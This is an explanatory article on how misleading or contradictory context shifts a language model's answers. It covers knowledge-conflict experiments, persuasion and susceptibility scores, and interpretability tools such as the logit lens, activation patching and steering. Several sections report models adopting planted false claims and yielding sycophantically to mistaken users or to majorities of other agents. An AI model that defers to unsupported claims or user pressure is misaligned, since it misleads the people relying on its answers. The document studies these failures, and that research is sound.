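# How misleading or contradictory context shifts a language model's internal representations away from known answers

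## Known answers, misleading context and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Training on very large collections of writing enables it to state many facts. For example, a current model answers "Paris" when asked "What is the capital of France?" But its answer also depends on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt is "The capital of France is Lyon. What is the capital of France?", the same model will often answer "Lyon".

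*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of prompts as its example. The clean prompt is the question alone, and the conflict prompt is the question preceded by the false sentence. The known answer is "Paris", which the model gives to the clean prompt, and the context answer is "Lyon". Researchers call a disagreement between what a model learned in training and the information in its prompt a knowledge conflict.

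Models often give the context answer instead of the known answer. Lou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on questions it had answered correctly without context, this time adding a passage in which a substitute replaced the right answer. It gave only the context answer 49.4% of the time and only the known answer 33.7% of the time. Larger models do this too. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave misleading documents to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models mostly adopted the document's wrong answer on every dataset except one, which consisted of blatantly false claims.

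The false sentence doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numerical settings learned in training. Given a fresh prompt without the false sentence, the model answers "Paris" again. Only the temporary computation that the model carries out on each prompt differs. The false sentence might keep the model from retrieving "Paris" at all during that run. The model might instead retrieve "Paris" but give "Lyon" a higher score. Or "Paris" might remain readable in the model's internal state without influencing the output.

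### What counts as a known answer

A model that gives a wrong answer after reading a false statement may simply not know the right one. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with false statements about capitals, book authors, company founders and other subjects. Small models almost never named a book's true author after reading a false one. However, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author for 0% of the books even without a false statement, so their wrong answers don't show that the prompt overrode something they knew. Models above roughly 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the facts about capitals and official languages unaided, so a false statement on those subjects usually contradicted something the model knew.

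For this reason, researchers in most studies first ask each question on its own and discard those the model gets wrong. Some are stricter than others. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, require one correct completion of a sentence. Lou and colleagues require correct answers to the question and to four paraphrases of it. Luo and colleagues, who use multiple-choice questions, keep a question only if each of their five models answers it correctly in at least 80% of repeated attempts. Of 150 questions, 86 passed both this test and an earlier check for suitability.

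Repetition matters more with multiple choice, where a model can guess. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses the same French example to argue that luck is a poor explanation for a correct free-form answer. The model could name thousands of cities, so even one correct reply among several paraphrases is strong evidence that it has the information. This standard is far more lenient than requiring five correct replies out of five. *Inside-Out* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded one, which measures how well the model ranks wordings of "Paris" above other plausible cities across all phrasings of the question. Knowledge is perfect when the model gets every such comparison right under every phrasing.

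Few questions pass a strict filter for known answers. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, counted a fact as known if a model answered both the original question and an independent paraphrase correctly. Of 1,500 questions, the weakest of their eight small models passed 1.5% and the strongest 20.9%. Each model therefore has its own set of known questions, and a fair comparison between two models can only use the questions that both passed. Answers that pass the filter can still be easy to dislodge. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, which passed the most questions, adopted a false answer under conversational pressure on 300 of its 313 known questions.

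From here on, a fact is "known" if the model gives the right answer without extra context, ideally under more than one wording of the question. This definition does not depend on how or where the model stores the fact.

### Kinds of misleading context

A false statement is the simplest way to set up a conflict, and several others appear in the literature.

| Kind of context | Example, with "What is the capital of France?" as the question |
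|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of France is Lyon." |
| True but irrelevant fact | "The capital of Italy is Rome." |
| Wrongly labelled examples | "Capital of Spain: Seville. Capital of Italy: Milan." |
| A user's mistaken opinion | "I'm fairly sure it is Lyon." |
| Instruction to answer falsely | "Give a wrong answer to the next question." |
| Role or conversation | A character who believes in Lyon, or several speakers who insist on it |

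These kinds of context give the model different information. A false statement supplies the wrong answer directly. Wrongly labelled examples do not mention France, so the model has to infer a pattern of error from them. An instruction to answer falsely names no city, and the model plausibly needs some representation of the right answer in order to avoid it. There is no reason to assume that one internal process covers all these cases.

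In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested how irrelevant facts affect BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. They gave it true passages about the wrong subject, each containing a plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 12.4 percentage points when the passage and question ran together, but by only 0.5 points when a special marker separated them. Much of the drop therefore depended on whether the format let BERT treat the passage as a separate text.

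A user's opinion adds social pressure, and giving way to it is usually called sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) distinguishes between a model replacing a correct answer with a false opinion the user has stated and a model wavering when asked only "are you sure?". The pressure can build in longer conversations. Dutta and colleagues used four steps: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. Pressure can also come from other AI systems. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies AI agents that yield to a majority of other agents.

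A model that follows its prompt is often doing the right thing. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with older training data should accept a prompt that reports the result. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that deferring to a mistaken user is the same useful habit, but with too much weight given to a weak source. In its tests, models followed a wrong claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's belief. Models that resisted users also resisted good sources. Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, while for a source described as trustworthy the figures were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions in that comparison, the model's first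 answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so the low figures for Opus 5 partly reflect missed corrections.

Shapira and colleagues propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model's shift from "Paris" to "Lyon" because of one unsupported sentence is unjustified, though the internal process may be the same as in a warranted correction.

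### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still favour because it is easy to analyse, and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B.

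The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in Pythia-6.9B. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads, and each head works out how strongly a given position should draw on itself and on each earlier position, then brings in a mixture weighted accordingly. The MLP block handles every position separately and transforms what it finds there. Both blocks add their output to the running vector at that position, the residual stream:

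$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{l}$ and $m_i^{l}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. A normalisation step rescales the state to a standard size before each block, so the attention block takes $\text{norm}(x^{l-1})$ as input and the MLP block takes $\text{norm}(x^{l-1}+a^{l})$.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the conflict prompt the false sentence comes first, so every token of the question can draw on "Lyon", but the states over the false sentence are unaffected by the question. Each block adds to the residual stream and can cancel earlier content only by adding its opposite. The final state at any position is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added, so it makes sense to ask how much a given block contributed to "Paris"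 and how much to "Lyon".

To predict the next token, the model takes the state at the last position $N$ after the last layer $L$, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A further formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_N^{L}), \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

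Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Lyon" is 2 higher than the logit for "Paris", "Lyon" is about 7.4 times as probable ($e^2$), whatever the other tokens' logits are. To produce an answer of several tokens, the model adds each chosen token to the end of its input and runs again.

### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of how a model gets from "France" to "Paris" goes back to two papers that later studies still take as their starting point. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. The model first completes a sentence such as "The capital of France is" in the normal way. The experimenter then repeats the run with random noise on the vectors for "France", and the probability of "Paris" drops. In a third run the noise stays, but the experimenter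 resets one internal state to the value it had in the normal run. How far the probability recovers is the indirect effect (IE) of that state:

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-2 this pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Mor Geva and colleagues found that MLP blocks in early layers add attributes of the subject to the representation at the subject's position. Attention in later layers then selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence and writes it to the last position.

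*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example with the basketball player Michael Jordan. An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP block there adds "basketball" in response to the combined name, and another head copies "basketball" to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

This picture does not fit every model equally well. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the causal tracing on newer models and found the familiar pattern in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the largest effects were in early attention blocks. The evidence for this exception is mixed. Disabling those blocks by the original method barely changed the result, and the difference reappeared only when Choe and colleagues used a harsher method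 that sets a block's output to zero. The exception is still a good reason to check whether layer-by-layer findings from one model family hold in another.

The conflict prompt adds a second route alongside recall, because attention can also carry "Lyon" from the text to the last position. Ortu and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on prompts of this kind, which first redefine a fact and then ask for it. The first MLP block raised the logit of the true answer at the subject's position in the second sentence from 0.9 to 1.93 on average. Recall therefore at least begins even when the prompt contains a false statement, though these values are small compared with the logits of around 15 that both answers reach in the final layer.

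### Reading and changing hidden states

The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer early:

$$z_i^{l} = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_i^{l})$$

Here norm is the normalisation that the model uses after its last layer. The formula can be applied at any layer because the residual stream has the same dimensions throughout, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains, but early layers may not represent information in a form that the output step can decode. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens yields nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, whereas a variant with a trained correction for each layer yields interpretable output earlier. If the logit lens doesn't show "Paris" at an early layer, that is therefore weak evidence that "Paris" is missing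 there.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. It uses a weighted sum of the entries in a state to predict some property of the text. A truth probe, for instance, predicts whether a statement is true. Like the lens, a probe is a correlational tool. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden states, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the model may not use it.

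Activation patching tests how an internal state affects a model's output by copying that state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues use one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower". Copying that state into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the lens's top-ranked word was a poor guide to the state's effect. For the French example, one would copy a state from the clean run into the conflict run and check whether the model answers "Paris" again. A patching result holds for the chosen prompts, position and measure of success, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions against treating it as a full explanation of the model's procedure.

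Steering is causal too. It adds a chosen vector $v$ to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Lou and colleagues define $v$ as the average state under clean prompts minus the average state under conflict prompts. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards known answers, and a negative one pushes it towards context answers. They describe the vector as a useful control axis but leave open how much of the mechanism it captures.

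Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object to the common inference that a layer controls X because X can be decoded from it. If a probe finds "Paris" under the conflict prompt, that is evidence that the answer was not erased. But the probe would find "Paris" equally well whether it still influenced the output and was outweighed by the other answer, or had no influence at all. To distinguish these two cases, an experimenter has to change the part of the state that carries "Paris" and see whether the relative probability of the two answers changes.

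## How far a context moves the answer probabilities

Any study of a model's internal states also needs a measure of its output. If a researcher changes the state at one layer, the measure has to capture how much more or less likely "Paris" becomes relative to "Lyon". Several measures exist, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of prompts.

### Counting answers

The simplest measure is how far accuracy on known answers drops between the clean prompt and the conflict prompt. Accuracy on the clean prompt is 100% by definition. Another measure, the share of context answers, counts only the cases in which the model switches to the answer the context suggests.

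A misleading context can lower accuracy by much more than it increases how often a model chooses the suggested wrong answer. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions that included "insufficient information" as an option. On questions the models had answered correctly, adding a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity lowered average accuracy to 56.84%. The models chose the suggested wrong answer 29.26% of the time, "insufficient information" 12.17% of the time, and another wrong option 1.73% of the time. Using the 43-point loss of accuracy to measure the pull of the suggested answer would therefore overstate it by almost half.

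Both measures depend only on which answer is most probable. If "Paris" falls from 0.90 to 0.51 and "Lyon" rises to 0.45, neither measure changes. If another few hundredths of probability then move from "Paris" to "Lyon", the answer becomes "Lyon" and the change counts as a full reversal.

### Measuring the shift in probability

The log-odds of the known answer against the context answer capture such partial movement:

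$$\ell = \ln\frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Lyon})}$$

When each answer is a single token, $\ell$ is the difference between the two logits, which makes it convenient for tracing how much each part of the model contributes. However, it does not account for any other answers. If "Paris" drops from 0.90 to 0.45 and "Lyon" from 0.02 to 0.01, the log-odds stay the same, even though the probability of the known answer has halved.

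Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes in all answers. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a P(a\mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{P(a\mid c,q)}{P(a\mid q)}$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. A context that changes nothing scores 0. Suppose that the false sentence about Lyon has the following effect:

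| Answer | Clean prompt | Conflict prompt | Contribution to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| Lyon | 0.02 | 0.70 | +2.49 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Persuasion is about 2.1 nats. The log-odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" fall by about 4.8, from 3.8 to −1.0, so the odds shift from 45 to 1 for "Paris" to 2.8 to 1 for "Lyon". Nearly all the persuasion comes from the rise in the probability of "Lyon", because the formula weights each answer by its probability after the context.

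Persuasion doesn't distinguish a shift toward the correct answer from a shift away from it. A true sentence that raises "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.99, with the remainder split evenly, has a small positive persuasion of about 0.07 nats. Correcting a mistaken model can score as much as misleading a well-informed one. If a model starts at 0.10 for "Paris", 0.80 for "Lyon" and 0.10 for all other answers, and a true sentence changes these to 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, persuasion is again about 2.1 nats.

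*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) recovers the direction of the shift by measuring movement towards a chosen target answer. In its simplest form, the paper's targeted persuasion score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. In the example, the score is +0.68 for "Lyon" and −0.65 for "Paris". A more general version sets a distance between each pair of answers, so that a shift from two stars to four counts as progress towards a five-star film rating. Nguyen and colleagues tried the simple version on 500 questions about official languages, each with a false context. Contexts generally scored higher when the model adopted their answer, but some scored high even when it didn't, an effect that counting answers would have missed.

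Du and colleagues also define a susceptibility score, which describes the question and not the context. It is the average persuasion over all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is, and it equals the mutual information between context and answer:

$$\chi(q)=\sum_c P(c)\,\psi(c,q)=I(C;A\mid q)=H(A\mid q)-H(A\mid C,q)$$

$H$ is entropy, or uncertainty about the answer, so susceptibility is how much that uncertainty falls once one knows which context the model saw. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and one always produces "Paris" while the other always produces "Lyon". Without knowing the context, an observer has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the answer. Learning the context removes all of it, so susceptibility is 0.69 nats, the maximum for that question. If both contexts produce the same answer probabilities, susceptibility is 0.

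Average persuasion equals the mutual information only if $P(a\mid q)$ is the average answer distribution over those contexts, as Du and colleagues define it. The table above uses probabilities from the clean prompt instead. When these differ from that average, average persuasion exceeds the mutual information.

In practice, Du and colleagues approximate the answer by its first token, so the score can't be used to distinguish a known answer from a context answer that begins with the same token. They also checked whether persuasion scores were higher for contexts whose answer the model adopted than for contexts that left its answer unchanged. In Pythia-6.9B, this held for 59% of open question types but only 34% of yes–no question types.

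Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tried to get past the first token with a coherent persuasion score. They sample ten answers with the context and ten without, sort each set into groups with the same meaning, and average the token probabilities within each group. The score is the mean KL divergence over all pairs made up of one group from each set:

$$\text{CP}=\frac{1}{RU}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\text{KL}(p_r,\,p_u)$$

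Here $R$ and $U$ are the numbers of groups without and with the context. This score also has no sign, though differences in wording affect it less than they affect a first-token score. Because of the averaging, it can be above zero even when the context has no effect. If a model answers "Paris" and "Lyon" in the same proportions with and without the context, the formula still compares "Paris" in one set with "Lyon" in the other.

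### Truth and scope

Wang and colleagues compared false statements with statements that are true but outside the question's scope, using pairs that support the same wrong answer. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The out-of-scope statement correctly gives the 2016 figure, while the false one gives that figure for 2015. The false statements led the six models to the wrong answer on 75.38% of the questions that the models had answered correctly without added context, compared with 29.26% for the out-of-scope statements.

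OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the second figure. It adopted the out-of-scope answer 72.79% of the time, almost as often as the false one, while the other five models averaged 20.55%. The rate also varied by subject, from 7.59% for one set of questions about places to 73.62% for questions about different entities with the same name. The paired statements differ in both truth and scope, so the gap between their rates can't be attributed to either alone.

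When Wang and colleagues asked the models in a separate request whether an out-of-scope statement applied to the question, the models correctly answered no in only 62.42% of cases. A model was less likely to choose the suggested answer when it had correctly rejected the statement as inapplicable, but it still chose that answer 20.34% of the time.

Adding a statement of the correct answer reduced the effect of out-of-scope statements to 0.91%. False statements still prevailed 21.01% of the time. This rate was 38.10% when the false statement came first and 3.91% when the correct one did. Both statements followed the question in these prompts, so the first statement's advantage could come from being first or from being nearer the question.

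A context moves the answer probabilities much less when it doesn't mention the subject of the question. Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 question types, and contexts that named the subject were significantly more persuasive for at least 95% of the open question types.

### Plausibility, repetition and wording

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied how plausible a contradiction was. In one example, the model believes that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible passage attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its own answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. This fits the exception Luo and colleagues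 found for blatantly false claims. When told to use only the passage, however, models showed no strong preference for plausible passages.

Earlier models were less likely to resist a wrong answer because it was absurd. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) placed misleading arguments before one-digit addition problems. Steering PaLM 2 models to a particular wrong sum was almost as easy as causing any error, and arguments for sums further from the correct one tended to succeed more often.

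A false claim shifts the answer probabilities more when fluent text supports it. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The probability of the context answer rose in all 31 of their models, with a median increase of 0.19 and a range of 0.01 to 0.57.

Longer passages also repeat the claim, so Sun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of explanation from that of repetition. They added a rationale to the contradicting passage and, as a control, repeated the original passage to about the same length. Models did at least as well with repetition as with the rationale when the task was to follow the passage, and repetition drew them away from their own answers less strongly when the task was to ignore it. The remaining errors tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt. Part of this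 effect may not be persuasion, since a token becomes more probable merely by having appeared.

Du and colleagues compared sentences such as "The capital of France is Lyon" with more assertive versions that began "Definitely". They found that the assertive versions were usually more persuasive for yes–no questions but not for open ones. They suspect that "definitely" makes the word "yes" more likely, which would mean the model has not become more confident in the claim itself.

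Even irrelevant text can change how often a model's answer follows a false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the share of answers taken from the context rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. The same filler lowered that share by up to 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 38.8 in Ministral models. Rewording the question had an even larger effect, with a switch from "Q: What is the capital of…? A:" to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…" changing Qwen3-14B's share of remembered answers by 95 points while the false statement stayed the same. A result from a single template may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles conflict in general.

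### Familiarity and certainty

There is some evidence that models hold on better to facts they have seen often, but it is uneven. In Pythia-6.9B, Du and colleagues found real people and places significantly less susceptible to context than invented ones for 73 of 122 types of open question. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models were less swayed by false capitals when the country was more familiar. Familiarity made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model. A model trained on that much text may store even rare facts firmly, or the frequency list they used may not reflect its training data well.

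*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that a model's certainty about a fact matters only in some situations. When the model is given only a document and a question, the quality of the document should matter most. When it has already committed to an answer, its certainty should determine whether it keeps that answer. When the instruction specifies which source to trust, the instruction should matter most.

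The test used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and sorted them into thirds by the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject. With one false sentence before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the context answer 94% to 100% of the time in every third. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a clear effect of popularity. In another condition, each model first answered the question and met the false sentence in the next turn of the conversation. Popular facts then fared better:

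| Model | Context answers, least popular third | Context answers, most popular third |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |

These results are weaker evidence that certainty protects an answer than the table suggests. Page views measure how popular a subject is, not how sure the model is of a fact about it. Jeripity Venkata did not restrict the questions to ones the models could already answer, and they got only 40% to 62% right without context, so resisting the context often meant keeping a wrong answer. The later turn also began with "New source disagrees", a warning that the single-document prompt lacked. That warning may have made the models less likely to follow the new source, whether or not they had already committed to an answer.

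In one condition, a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. Knowing the answer gave most of the models almost no protection in this format. Llama gave the context answer on 56.6% of the questions it had originally got right and on 83.0% of those it had got wrong. In the other four models, the gap was at most 4.5 points and not statistically significant. GPT-5.5, for example, gave the context answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right and 98.3% of the rest.

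Marjanović and colleagues tested whether a fact's tendency to change affects how easily context overrides it. They classed a fact as static if nobody had edited it on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and as temporal if it had more than one edit. They paired each question with two versions of a Wikipedia excerpt, the original and one with a similar but wrong answer swapped in. Static facts were easier to override. Llama-2-7B switched to the excerpt's answer in 78.4% of static cases and 61.0% of temporal ones, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B showed gaps of similar size. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that facts with several versions in the training data leave a model with competing answers, which are hard to displace with a passage.

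However, the three models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly without an excerpt, and half of the excerpts were unaltered. In most cases, then, the model didn't already know the answer, and the excerpt often supplied the correct one. The result is much better evidence of how readily models take up an answer from a passage than of how easily a passage overrides a static fact they already know.

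Jeripity Venkata found no such effect of edits, although popularity did predict resistance. This may be because Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. The proposed explanation, that the 450 questions concern stable facts, unlike those in *DYNAMICQA*, is less likely because both studies drew these questions from PopQA.

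### What the task asks for

The instruction can greatly change how often a model gives a false document's answer. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models 100 questions with the same false sentence under two instructions. When told to use only the document, all five gave its answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%.

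The false sentence was in the prompt both times, so its presence alone did not stop the first three models from producing another answer. This is evidence against the idea that reading "Lyon" erases "Paris", at least in these cases. It doesn't show that "Paris" survives when the model does answer "Lyon", because the instruction came before the document and could have changed how the model processed the false sentence.

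Telling models to be careful can reduce correct answers as well as wrong ones. Wang and colleagues told their models to answer only from applicable context and otherwise to choose "insufficient information". With out-of-scope statements, the share of suggested wrong answers fell from 29.26% to 15.06%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 56.84% to 6.99%. The models declined to answer 77.85% of the time because they followed the instruction, which didn't allow them to rely on what they already knew.

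Such instructions work badly when false text appears to answer the question. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing from all five passages, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those replies repeated the planted answer. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first barely helped.

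Setiawan also had the models answer without any passages and abstain if that answer differed from the one they gave using the passages. This cut the figure to 13.3%, but the models answered only 33.4% of questions when the passages were sound, down from 79.3%. Since the models could answer just 12% of the questions without passages, most of these failures involve facts they did not know.

### Why similar experiments give different results

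Results that look contradictory often come from different designs.

| Study | Did the model know the answer? | Form of answer | Misleading text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One correct reply required | Multiple choice | One false statement | 75% context answers |
| Jeripity Venkata | No check (40–62% correct alone) | Free | One false sentence | 94–100% context answers in four of five models |
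| Sun and colleagues | Same belief under several wordings required | Multiple choice, after an explanation | Plausible passage | GPT-5.2's own-knowledge accuracy falls from 89.2% to 33.7% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | No check (7–13% correct alone) | Free | Wikipedia excerpts, half of them altered | 45–78% moved to the excerpt's answer |
| Setiawan | No check (12% correct alone) | Free, with abstention | One altered passage among five | 41.6% answered |

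Even within one study, the size of the effect depends on how strictly known answers are checked. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues changed the order of the options and kept only those questions a model got right in all three orders. The share of answers that followed the context dropped from 71.10% to 55.27% after a false statement, and from 27.67% to 18.39% after an out-of-scope statement. Some of the answers that had looked like overridden knowledge were probably lucky guesses, but false statements still displaced more than half of the answers that passed the stricter check.

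The answer format may explain part of the gap between 75% and the near-total deference that Jeripity Venkata observed. A multiple-choice prompt includes the known answer among its options, while a free-answer prompt contains only the context answer. This remains a conjecture because the two experiments also used different models and questions.

The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 look harder to reconcile. Both models were told to use their own knowledge, yet a contradicting text misled one on most questions and the other on very few. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and chose questions with two defensible answers, so real sources support their plausible contradictions. Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence and warned the model that the sentence might be wrong. A model could reasonably respond differently to these two kinds of text.

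The effect of false text also depends on how researchers produce it. Jeripity Venkata begins with two older experiments. Models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in the first and accepted the new answer about 96% of the time in the second. The first experiment swapped a name inside an existing passage, which can leave the rest of the text at odds with the new answer, while the second used passages written to support the new answer throughout. This difference in coherence may explain the gap. The gains that Fouilhé and colleagues measured with coherent passages fit this explanation, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly.

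Tests with artificial passages can exaggerate a model's resistance to context as well as its tendency to follow it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a keynote lecture, compares such passages with DRUID, a collection of claims paired with evidence found on the web. Models rejected real evidence less often than artificial tests had suggested, and the documents returned by a search rarely directly contradicted what a model knew.

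## The layers at which the prediction turns

The output probabilities show that "Lyon" ended up more likely than "Paris", but not at which layer this happened. To find out, researchers run the clean prompt and the conflict prompt, apply the logit lens to the last position after every layer, and plot the known answer's score against depth. The two curves usually stay close through the early layers and then diverge.

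The shape of the conflict curve matters as much as the layer where the two curves diverge. If "Paris" rises and then falls, the model began to predict the known answer and later layers reversed the prediction. If "Paris" never rises, the false sentence may have kept the model from retrieving it, or the model may represent it in a form that the lens can't detect.

### The tuned lens

A better lens makes the last of these explanations less likely. The tuned lens, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* proposes as a remedy for the logit lens's failures in models such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM, inserts a trained correction for each layer $l$:

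$$\tilde P_l = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l x^{l} + b_l)\big)$$

Here $A_l$ is a matrix and $b_l$ a vector, and the model's own weights stay fixed. Training brings the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction $P_L$ on ordinary text:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(P_L\,\|\,\tilde P_l)\big]$$

The corrected predictions fit real text much better than those of the logit lens, and the features that most influence them also influence the model's own output.

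Training a tuned lens requires no examples of the task under study, so the lens can't simply learn the task's answers, as a probe might. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so it may pick up early cues to an answer that the model has not yet worked out. If a tuned-lens curve favours "Lyon" at layer 5, that might mean only that "Lyon" in a prompt is a good predictor of "Lyon" in the reply. The plain logit lens is less open to this objection. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that an answer the logit lens recovers lies along a direction that the model itself later reads, whereas a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

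### False labels and the critical layer

Halawi and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work, using wrongly labelled examples as the misleading context. They gave eleven models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new case to classify. The 14 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical entailment and topic. In the main condition, every label was wrong in a consistent way. For example, all sports stories in a prompt might be labelled "business" and all business stories "technology". The comparison prompt contained the same kind of examples with correct labels, which makes it more helpful than a prompt with no examples.

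GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 wrongly labelled examples than after 40 correctly labelled ones. Its accuracy fell by 15 points with random labels and by 12 when half the labels were wrong. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples taught, so its errors weren't just random.

Halawi and colleagues then computed accuracy at every layer with the logit lens. They define the critical layer $l^*$ as the first at which the gap between the two prompts reaches half its final size:

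$$G(l)=\text{Acc}_{\text{correct labels}}(l)-\text{Acc}_{\text{wrong labels}}(l), \qquad l^{*}=\min\{\,l : G(l)\ge \tfrac{1}{2}G(L)\,\}$$

In GPT-J, the accuracy curves for correct and wrong labels diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy rose similarly with both kinds of label up to about that depth, then kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. The curves diverged at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and between layers 10 and 13 of 44 in an instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B. The split therefore comes a quarter to half of the way through these models, although much of the loss in accuracy builds up later.

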